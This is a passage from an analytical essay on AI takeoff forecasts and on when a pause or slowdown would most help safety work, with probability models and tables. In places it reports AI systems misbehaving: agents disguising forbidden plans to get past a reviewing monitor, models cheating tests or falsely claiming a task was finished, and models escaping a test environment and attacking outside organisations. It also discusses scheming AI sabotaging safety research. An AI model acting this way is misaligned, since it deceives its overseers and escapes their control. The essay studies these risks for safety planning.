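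The forecasts from August 2026 onwards assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner can add the delay from a pause or a cap directly to the forecast gap. If governments intervene and the gap turns out longer, that does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

Lifland's two-year median is harder to use in this way because he gave it before the group had settled on this condition. If his figure included, say, six months for expected regulation, the gap at full speed would be 18 months. A planner who added a six-month slowdown to the two years would get 30 months instead of the correct 24.

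### The update of November 2026

The newest forecasts predict much faster progress in the near future. After METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, all the forecasters in the November update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

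The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has changed since 2025, when it required many copies working at thirty times human speed. A company now has one if it would do better with only its automated researchers than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

The update focuses on these two milestones, but its probabilities also bear on takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything can also do the research, so TED-AI can hardly come first. Then in half of the futures where the superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, TED-AI does too. This forecaster must think there is a good chance that this part of the gap lasts only months.

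Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will exist. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also kept only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the speed-up it derived from METR's report. Their median date was February 2027. The median moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because such runs tend to have slower growth.

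The runs that survive this filtering are unusual. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The surviving runs are the relevant ones if METR's estimate is right, but if it is too high, they describe a world in which AI improves itself faster than it does in ours. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not firmly explain why their model had been so far off.

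Other observers have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow quickly once one exists. He therefore disagrees with the group more about when takeoff starts than about how long it lasts. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that takeoff would be slow, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

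### Forecasters who expect no rapid takeoff

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He says that better data could change his conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the loop was probably still too weak, but by their measure it fell short by less than a factor of two.

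Both calculations concern the help AI gives today. They are good reasons to doubt that a takeoff has already begun, but weaker evidence about how long one would last after the automated coder arrives, since AI would be doing far more of the research by then and the loop could be much stronger.

Naam's later argument, made in November 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is about how well AI does real work. It compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecasts use time horizons, meaning the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while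 real research is messier.

This does not directly contradict METR's finding of a twofold acceleration. METR studied Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. METR's result also applies at least to tasks that are easy to measure, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out, and Naam would expect AI to look best on those tasks. If he is right about messy work, the automated coder will arrive later than benchmarks suggest. The rest of the gap could be longer too, because research taste and most professional work are even harder to grade automatically than code.

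## Why time near full automation may be worth more than time before it

Anyone who can delay AI by only a few months has to choose which months. Many people would wait until AI does most AI research, because they think a month of safety work will be worth more then than it is now. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls a pause timed in this way a "surgical pause". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the same strategy as getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping to do safety work. The argument has four premises:

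1. Once AI can automate research, it can do much of the safety work too.
2. The models available by then will closely resemble the dangerous ones that come next.
3. Evidence of danger will be stronger, so companies and governments will accept a higher price for delay.
4. The supply of delay is limited, so a month used early is a month lost later.

It follows that companies and governments should save their delay for the period near full automation. Premises 1 to 3 imply that late months are more valuable, but they give no reason to turn down early ones. The argument also needs premise 4, because early delay is a mistake only if it uses up late delay.

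### How much safety work AI can do

Suppose 100 people work on AI safety and a slowdown gives them six months. Without help from AI, they do 50 researcher-years of work. If AI makes them five times as productive, they do the equivalent of 250, so each late month is worth five early ones.

The most direct evidence that AI can do such work comes from an experiment published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to do alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI behave as its developers intend. The agents had to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models. Four concerned honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The other six were jailbreaks (tricking a model into helping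 with something harmful), prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads), privacy violations, power seeking, social bias, and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. It then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked on each failure and could see one another's results. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. The score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

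share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 85% on a test has gained 45 of the 60 points it was missing, or 75%. Each failure had three to five tests, combined so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large.

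Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field and had up to eight hours each. On all seven of the ten failures that their ideas covered, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%.

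These figures make the agents look better than they are. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which favours lucky results. The 20% is also an average, and the best human proposal on deception did much better, since Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The agents are much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a human researcher.

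A late slowdown would probably need weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and Chen and colleagues tried this too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Training on these examples closed 65% of the distance on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than half a doubling of effective compute. The gap in capability between an automated coder and superintelligence is much larger.

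The experiment also covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did not mention this limit. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark for agents to improve on, and nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI works on something for days, which would slow the research down. An agent that tests a method every half hour can run almost 100 tests in two days. If each test takes three days, six months allows only about 60, run one after another.

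### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even an AI with no wish to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. In capability research, researchers can quickly test on a benchmark whether a change has worked. Safety researchers cannot release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the AI they are worried about. They cannot check this judgement against a known answer, and people are often bad at making it.

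Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person probably would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested recognize the test.

Several papers can also make the same mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the model is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous is one in ten billion. If all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Copies of the same AI have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a million of them may provide much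 less evidence than a million independent researchers would.

Current AI systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time, according to company documents cited by Bowkis and colleagues. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily, but that may change as tasks get harder to check.

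If AI can help only with the half of safety work that is easy to check, it can at most double the researchers' output, however capable it becomes. The six late months in the example would then yield at most 100 researcher-years instead of 250, and a late month would be worth at most two early ones. Researchers hope to extend AI's help to the other half, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge, but these methods have unsolved problems. People need to solve those problems before they rely on AI's answers, which is a reason to want some of the extra time early.

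### Sabotage by the AI that does the research

Late months could be worth even less if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. Such an AI could sabotage the work meant to make its successor safe, and the successor could do the same to the next one.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported results. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they often revealed the cheating in their written reasoning. The monitor was also the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so if that model had been scheming, the monitor might have been too.

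AI agents have already caused harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that future models with unintended goals could undermine safeguards while helping to build their successors. The July attack was a failure of control, but it is not evidence that AI has tried to corrupt safety research.

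### Models that resemble the dangerous ones

Late months could be more valuable even if AI did none of the safety work. Before companies build AI that threatens humanity, they may build AI that is similar but not yet that dangerous. Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* predicts that alignment work on those systems will be especially useful because they will have much the same structure and behaviour. By then researchers will also know better which problems to work on. *Slowing AI* points out that a company can pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a particular model safe, only once it has the model.

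The August experiment gives some reason to think that earlier work keeps its value, since methods developed on small models still worked on larger ones. But a model 4.7 times as large is a modest test. Bowkis and colleagues warn that techniques that work on AI weaker than people may fail on AI stronger than people. If they are right, safety researchers should want to study models as close as possible to the dangerous ones. The most informative model would be one just short of dangerous, but nobody knows exactly where that point is.

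### Evidence and willingness to pay

As AI becomes more capable, its dangers should become easier to demonstrate. A serious but limited accident, often called a warning shot, could persuade governments to make sacrifices they would refuse to make today. Davidson notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time for such evidence to appear and for people to respond to it, so this reason for waiting is weakest when the gap is short.

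More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have already signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, expect political pressure to grow if progress speeds up and serious risks appear, and they fear that politicians would then act in haste. Their example of a bad policy is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deny computing power to the rest of the economy.

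The cost of stopping will rise too. An AI that can replace much of a company's staff is worth far more than one that helps employees write code. Its owner will have more to lose from a pause and more money to spend on preventing one. Greater willingness to bear the cost of a delay will help only if it grows faster than that cost.

### Whether early and late delay come from one supply

A single company uses up its lead when it delays, so delaying early leaves it less time to delay late, unless it can pull ahead again. Government policy may work differently. *Slowing AI* concludes that early and late delay through policy largely do not compete, because rules that slow dangerous AI today make similar rules more likely in future.

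Grace (2026), in *AI pause*, similarly argues against the idea of a fixed amount of "pausing credit". Many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would show them that it is possible. Governments would also have built the machinery for a second one. She argues that if a pause is the most important thing governments ever do, they should not be trying it for the first time when it matters.

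Readers of her essay were divided. One doubted that COVID-19 had made people more willing to accept measures against the next pandemic. Another thought that a pause at a time of low risk might discredit the idea, and that an early pause was about as likely to hurt a later one as to help it. A third pointed out that people who expect to get only a few months usually have in mind a pause by one company or country, which can last only as long as its lead over competitors.

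The form of an early slowdown also matters. A temporary ban on very large training runs uses up the leading companies' lead by holding them back while others catch up. A higher price for compute slows everyone by roughly the same amount. Stopping ideas from spreading slows the followers most and could extend the lead. But campaigners may not get the form they want. *We're not ready* raises the concern that a call for a pause now could produce only a partial one, covering some countries and not others.

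To see how much the politics could matter, suppose that a six-month late pause has a 30% chance of happening, so the expected late delay is 1.8 months. If an early pause raises that chance to 50%, the expected delay grows to three months. If a backlash lowers it to 10%, the expected delay shrinks to 0.6 months.

### The overhang

An early pause could also directly shorten the late period. During the pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, and companies can use both when it ends. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang, or a compute overhang when it consists of chips.

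*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows how an overhang could make takeoff faster. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale:

capability = log(spending) + log(computation per dollar) + log(capability per unit of computation)

The last term is software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed level. If a pause stops work on software while spending and chips keep growing, AI reaches that level with more chips and less efficient software. The company then has more software improvements left to find and more chips to run the AI researchers looking for them.

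In the model's main illustration, when companies scale up spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff roughly doubles, from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Nearly all of the increase comes from being able to run more AI researchers. Without the extra researchers, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. A pause in software research should have a similar effect on takeoff speed. Several of the model's inputs are somewhat arbitrary, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

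Whether an early pause is worthwhile despite an overhang depends on how much late time it costs. Suppose an automated coder would arrive in 24 months and superintelligence 12 months after that. Governments stop development for six months, starting now. The automated coder arrives in month 30, but the overhang cuts the gap from 12 months to nine, so superintelligence arrives in month 39 instead of month 36. The pause has added six early months and removed three late ones. If a late month is worth v early months, then:

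net gain, in early months = 6 − 3v

The trade breaks even when a late month is worth two early ones. The table shows how this break-even ratio changes with the amount of late time lost.

| Late months lost to a six-month early pause | Break-even value of a late month, in early months | Net gain if a late month is worth 2 early ones | Net gain if a late month is worth 5 early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
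| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −4 | −19 |

In the example of the 100 safety researchers, a late month was worth five early ones if AI could help with all of their work, and at most two if it could help with only half. A six-month early pause that loses three late months is a mistake if each late month is worth five early ones, and breaks even if each is worth two. The political backlash reduced the expected late delay by 1.2 months. On its own, that would make a six-month early pause a mistake only if a late month were worth more than five early ones.

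The calculation assumes that all the lost time comes out of the gap. If the pause ends long before the automated coder arrives, companies may put their stored chips to work immediately and make up the three months before the gap begins. The automated coder would arrive in month 27, and the gap would still last 12 months. Superintelligence would again arrive in month 39, but the pause would have added three months before the automated coder and taken none from the gap. In practice, some of the lost time would probably come out of each period.

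One reply to the overhang argument is that governments could also limit chip production during a pause. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, it grows to about 1.8 times its original size during a six-month pause. Limiting chip production so that capacity grew by only 10% would cut the chip overhang from 0.86 of a doubling to 0.14. If the whole three-month loss came from chips and shrank in proportion, it would fall to about half a month. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a late month was worth more than about 12 early ones.

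A pause might slow chip production even without such a limit, because companies that cannot train bigger models need fewer new chips. But they would still want chips to run their existing models, and a limit on chips would not stop them from using ideas that researchers have saved up. The possible size of a sudden jump also depends on the share of existing chips that companies already use for training. A company whose largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips could in principle scale up a hundredfold, while one that uses 20% could scale up only fivefold.

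Some people argue that the overhang is a reason to develop AI faster now. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that AI advances build on one another, so a small early step can bring the first lethal AI much closer. The overhang model does not support general acceleration either, because in its examples higher spending before takeoff makes takeoff faster.

### The case for an early halt

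Advocates of an early halt reject the choice between early and late months because they think the late period is too dangerous to enter. Grace argues that some models already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that models are improving very fast. She argues that people who wait until they are confident of the danger will act far too late, and she doubts that anyone could stop at the right moment.

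The warning that others are waiting for may never come, because a misaligned AI that is smarter than people has a strong reason to behave well until it is sure of winning, as a commenter on Grace's essay points out. AI's help with safety research would also come from systems that people do not yet know how to trust. The same systems could speed up capability research too, probably more than safety research, because capability results are easier to check. Another commenter thinks that aligning superintelligence is an absurd idea. If that is right, the months near full automation have no special value for safety research, and the only protection is never to build superintelligence.

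Slowing down late is worthwhile only if the work done in that time reduces risk by more than the delay adds. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers go straight to it. If they instead spend six months making it safer, there is a 1% chance each month that the AI they already have causes a catastrophe. That adds up to a risk of about 6% over the six months, so the slowdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the later risk from 30% to below about 26%. If the monthly risk is 5%, the slowdown has to cut the later risk to below 5%.

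An early halt avoids the monthly risk while it lasts, but companies still have to go through the same dangerous period once development resumes. The halt therefore reduces the overall risk only if it is permanent or people use it to make that period safer. Grace does not say what conditions would allow development to resume, and some of her readers saw this as a serious omission. One feared that an agency created to stop AI would never let development restart, and compared the situation to the regulation of nuclear power. A permanent halt would also mean giving up whatever cures and other benefits more advanced AI could bring.

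Researchers could still use AI during an early halt. The agents in the August experiment ran on a model that already exists, so they would be available even if a pause began today. Researchers would miss only the extra help that better models could give, which may be small for the work that is hardest to check.

Fist and Khan propose preparing for a slowdown now without starting one. They want governments to learn more about automated AI research, work out which kinds are too risky, and develop technology to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement. None of this uses up a lead or creates an overhang, and all of it would help with an early slowdown as well as a late one. They also want to extend America's lead over its rivals to give it more time to manage the risks. As one reader objected, that would presumably mean speeding up some of the research they want to be able to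 slow down.

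## How much a delay adds when the gap is short and when it is long

The six-month delay in the opening example tripled a three-month gap but lengthened a five-year gap by only a tenth. The effect on safety depends on how long it takes to solve the safety problem, meaning the work that people must finish during the gap for superintelligence to be safe. Nobody knows even roughly how long that will take, but a simple model can account for this uncertainty.

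### The central calculation

Suppose the problem takes between one month and 240 months (20 years), and that each doubling within this range is equally likely to contain the true figure. The problem is then as likely to take two to four months as 50 to 100. If the gap lasts T months, the chance of solving the problem in time is:

chance of success = ln(T) / ln(240)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares a six-month pause with a cap that halves the pace of progress for the whole gap. Six months is within the two to nine months that Greenblatt allows a leading company.

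| Gap | Chance of success without delay | Chance with a six-month pause | Gain from the pause | Gain from halving the pace | Delay from halving the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 12.6 points | 3 months |
| 12 months | 45% | 53% | 7.4 points | 12.6 points | 12 months |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% | 4.1 points | 12.6 points | 24 months |
| 60 months | 75% | 76% | 1.7 points | 12.6 points | 60 months |

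The pause adds more than eleven times as much to the chance of success when the gap is shortest as when it is longest. That is no reason to want a fast takeoff, because a company with a short gap has a lower chance of success to begin with. A company with a three-month gap has a 40% chance after its pause, which is still less than the 45% that a company with a 12-month gap has without one. It would have to pause for 57 months to match a five-year gap.

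Halving the pace always doubles the gap, so it always adds the same 12.6 points of safety, but when the gap is longer, so is the delay, and more people die during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. If it could prevent all those deaths, a three-month delay would result in more than 15 million deaths, and a 60-month delay in about 310 million.

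The pause adds little to a long gap partly because it is often unnecessary. With a five-year gap, researchers have a 75% chance of finishing before the pause begins. If they haven't finished and can tell that they haven't, the problem takes more than 60 months, and six more months give them a 6.9% chance of solving it. The same calculation for a three-month gap gives 25%. The pause still helps more in the short gap, but now less than four times as much.

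This is an argument for stopping until AI meets safety conditions instead of fixing a pause in advance, since developers then delay only when they need to. Similarly, when Bostrom added safety tests to a model of when to launch superintelligence, the best policy was to launch early if a system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. However, the tests he modelled could usually identify a terrible system but could not reliably tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk.

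### Where the assumption comes from

The formula is a special case of one that Cotton-Barratt developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In his model a problem stays unsolved until people have spent a certain amount of resources on it, and then it is completely solved. Nobody knows that amount in advance, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. If it could lie anywhere from x to y, with every doubling equally likely, then:

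chance of success with z resources = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Setting x to one month and y to 240 gives the formula above. Cotton-Barratt calls the even spread a crude approximation, because real beliefs about difficulty tend to peak somewhere in the middle and tail off on either side.

Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. A range of 1 to 240 months fails because it puts 42% on the first ten months. To pass, the range would have to run from one month to about 180 years. The pause would then add 14 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem with a three-month gap, and 1.2 points with a five-year gap. All the gains shrink by the same proportion, so the relative advantage of the short gap doesn't depend on where the range ends. He also notes that some problems are impossible. If there is a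 30% chance that this one is, every gain falls by 30%.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied the same reasoning to AI safety. If advanced AI comes early, people will have done less safety work by the time they need it, so an extra unit of work is worth more. He asked colleagues for rough estimates, and their median guess was that AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. But they expected the later case to receive ten times as much work, which made an extra unit of work aimed at early AI about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI. Cotton-Barratt was comparing arrival dates, but the same mathematics applies to gaps of different lengths.

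He also tried a model in which safety work attracts more safety work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. This removed the early case's advantage and made work aimed at later AI about 50% more valuable. A slowdown could have a similar effect if it drew more people into the field. A permanent 10% increase in safety work would by itself add 1.7 points, whether the gap was short or long.

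The central calculation ignores all safety work done before the gap. Ord's earlier essay on the timing of work against existential risks gives some support for this. He argues that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so specific research done decades ahead could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He later added Cotton-Barratt's argument as a major reason to do some of it early anyway. Good preparation makes a short gap less dangerous and reduces the value of a late pause. If earlier work were worth 12 months of work in the gap, the pause would add only 6.1 points with a three-month gap and 1.5 with a five-year gap.

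### If the problem takes a definite time

The logarithm reflects people's uncertainty about how long the problem will take to solve. If it takes a fixed time, someone who knew that time would value a pause very differently. Suppose it takes exactly 24 months. With a three-month gap, a six-month pause gives researchers nine months, which is not enough. With an 18-month gap, the same pause gives them the 24 months they need, so they succeed only if there is a pause. With a five-year gap, they finish three years before superintelligence even without a pause, so pausing adds nothing.

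The table shows how much a six-month pause adds, in percentage points, under this assumption and several others.

| How long the problem takes | 3-month gap | 12-month gap | 18-month gap | 24-month gap | 60-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 240 months, each doubling equally likely | 20.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Up to 240 months, chance rising with the square root of time | 8.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
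| Up to 240 months, each month equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 months of unavoidable work, then 1 to 240 months as in the first row | 0 | 32.7 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Exactly 24 months | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the pause helps most when the gap is shortest, because the chance of success rises fastest at the start. When every month is equally likely to bring the solution, the pause helps the same amount whatever the length of the gap. In the last two rows, the pause helps most when the gap is of medium length, because researchers cannot succeed until they have done a minimum amount of work.

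Some evidence supports the logarithmic shape. Cotton-Barratt showed that a research field should have roughly logarithmic returns if it contains many problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. Researchers solve the easy problems first, and each doubling of effort then yields roughly the same benefit. A pause will almost always let researchers solve a few more problems if AI safety is a collection of such problems, but it may achieve nothing if AI safety is a single problem.

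Cotton-Barratt's review of historical examples includes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. US approvals of new drugs followed the same pattern. But another study he cites found logarithmic behaviour only in mature fields, while in young ones the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total. AI safety is a young field, and with square-root returns the pause adds only about three times as much to a three-month gap as to a five-year one. However, as he acknowledges, counting leading contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress.

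The fourth row of the table comes from an exception he allows: a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is slow but predictable. Safety work could well have such a slow part. If developers must watch an AI work on long projects before they can trust it, better ideas won't help them finish sooner. The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how long this part takes. If it takes 12 months, adding a six-month pause to a three-month gap still leaves too little time. If it takes two months, the same pause adds 35.5 points, more than it would if the task had no slow part.

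Bostrom's account of safety progress also suggests that a delay adds more when the gap is short. He expects progress to be fastest just after researchers first have an AGI to study. This very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace, and then very slow progress. On this schedule, a six-month pause after a three-month gap comes while safety work is still moving quickly, whereas a pause after a five-year gap comes when most of the easier gains have already been made.

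But Bostrom's researchers study a system that stays at the same level of capability, while in a real gap new models keep replacing the old ones. If each new model brings new problems, five years of safety work counts for less than five years spent on one system. In the extreme case, a new model arrives every six months and makes all earlier work useless. At the end of a five-year gap, researchers would have had only six months with the latest model. A six-month pause would double that and add 12.6 points instead of 1.7. Existing methods probably carry over to new models at least in part, so the actual gain should lie between these figures. The difference is still large enough that a pause near the end of a long gap could be worth much more than in the central calculation.

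The pace of safety work also affects how long a delay should last. Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today, found that both very fast and very slow progress favour short delays. When progress is very fast, a short delay provides most of the safety benefit. When it is very slow, waiting adds little safety while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. In many of the cases he considered, the best delay lasted from a few months to a few years.

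### If AI speeds up safety work too

If the gap lasted only three months, that would be because AI was doing research extremely quickly. The same AI might do safety research just as quickly. In that case, months are the wrong measure of how much safety work can be done, and a short gap may allow as much as a long one.

Suppose research goes 20 times as fast in a three-month gap as in a five-year gap. If safety research speeds up by the same factor, both gaps hold 60 months' worth of it at the slower pace. Both then give a 75% chance of success, so the short gap is no longer worse to begin with.

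A pause is still worth far more when the gap is short. In a six-month pause, the faster AI does 120 months' worth of safety research, which raises the total from 60 months' worth to 180 and the chance of success from 75% to 95%. This is the same 20-point gain as before, because with logarithmic returns only the ratio of the new total to the old one matters, and speeding up all safety work doesn't change that ratio. The objection therefore weakens the case against a fast takeoff but not the case for pausing during one.

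Even a small amount of safety research that AI cannot speed up puts the short gap at a serious disadvantage again. If AI cannot speed up a tenth of the research and makes the rest 20 times as fast, the whole goes only about seven times as fast. The three-month gap then holds 21 months' worth of safety research, and the chance of success is 55% instead of 75%. If AI cannot speed up half of the research, the chance is 32%.

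Some of the work will probably be slow, partly because experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect people to become a limit too, because faster technological progress leaves them less time to think between developments. If technology moved ten times as fast, they suggest, it would be as though people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

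Institutions can be slower still. America's drug regulator has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and its meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced the trial results. A 15-day notice period would use up a sixth of a three-month gap. AI can draft a safety assessment in minutes, but if officials or company directors have to understand it before they decide, the decision will take much longer. A company could avoid this delay by letting AI make the decision, but it would then be relying on the system whose safety was in doubt.

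Safety research may also have to happen in stages, as Trammell argues for research in general. Ord saw this as a reason to start early, though it was the consideration he was least sure of, and the business examples he knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most. That is a short time for someone preparing decades ahead, as he was, but it could be longer than the whole gap between automated coding and superintelligence. Suppose safety work needs eight one-month stages in sequence. A three-month gap leaves time for only three of them, however many AIs take part. Adding a six-month pause would leave time for all eight.

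### The risks that a longer gap adds

A longer gap has the benefits described so far, but it also prolongs a dangerous period. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a slower takeoff gives AI progress more time to spread around the world, so more companies and governments would have powerful AI. It also leaves more time for AI that is not yet superintelligent to change relations between countries, or the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Bostrom fears that such systems could help people make new biological weapons or control swarms of armed drones, or could give great powers so much to gain or lose that they go to war.

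Suppose these dangers add up to a 1% chance of catastrophe in every month of the gap, including any pause. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance of solving the safety problem multiplied by the chance of getting through the gap:

chance of a good outcome = ln(T) / ln(240) × 0.99^T

| Gap | Chance of a good outcome without delay | Change from a six-month pause | Change from halving the pace |
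|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | +17.2 points | +11.3 points |
| 12 months | 40% | +3.8 points | +5.4 points |
| 24 months | 46% | +0.3 points | −2.0 points |
| 60 months | 41% | −1.5 points | −14.7 points |

The best gap now lasts about two and a half years. The pause is still very valuable when the gap is three months, but it does harm when the gap is five years. The effect of halving the pace now also depends on the length of the gap. Halving it in a five-year gap does great damage because it adds five more years of risk. If the monthly risk were lower, delay would remain worthwhile in longer gaps.

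But the risk may not be the same every month. If a rival is seven months behind the leader and the gap is three months, the leader has superintelligence before the rival has an automated coder. If the leader alone pauses for six months, the rival gets an automated coder two months before the leader gets superintelligence. In a five-year gap, the rival has an automated coder for most of the time anyway, so a short pause makes less difference to the number of dangerous developers. A pause has the greatest benefit when the gap is short, but the danger of letting in another developer may also be greatest then.

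A pause also adds more to the risk of theft when the gap is short. Suppose spies have a 2% chance each month of stealing the leader's model. Over a three-month gap, the chance that they succeed at least once is 6%, and a six-month pause raises it to 17%. Over a five-year gap, the chance is already 70%, and the same pause raises it only to 74%. Better security could reduce these figures, and a long gap gives companies more time to install it. A stolen model also becomes less useful if the leader keeps improving its own, but during a pause the leader's model stops improving and the thief can catch up.

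Spreading AI development among more developers can also make people safer. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that a faster takeoff leaves fewer developers, which makes it more likely that one of them could gain power over everyone else. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay by Kokotajlo and co-authors that proposes a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries develop superintelligence slowly. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Outsiders could then check the work without being able to take the model. If the weights stayed secret and all the developers slowed down together, a longer gap would add much less risk than it would during a race.

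## Whether a late slowdown could begin in time

The calculations above assume that a pause takes effect as soon as someone wants it. In practice, people have to notice that AI has reached the relevant point, then decide to slow down, then carry out the decision. If these steps take two months in total, they use up two thirds of a three-month gap but only a twelfth of a two-year one.

### How much capability a lag costs

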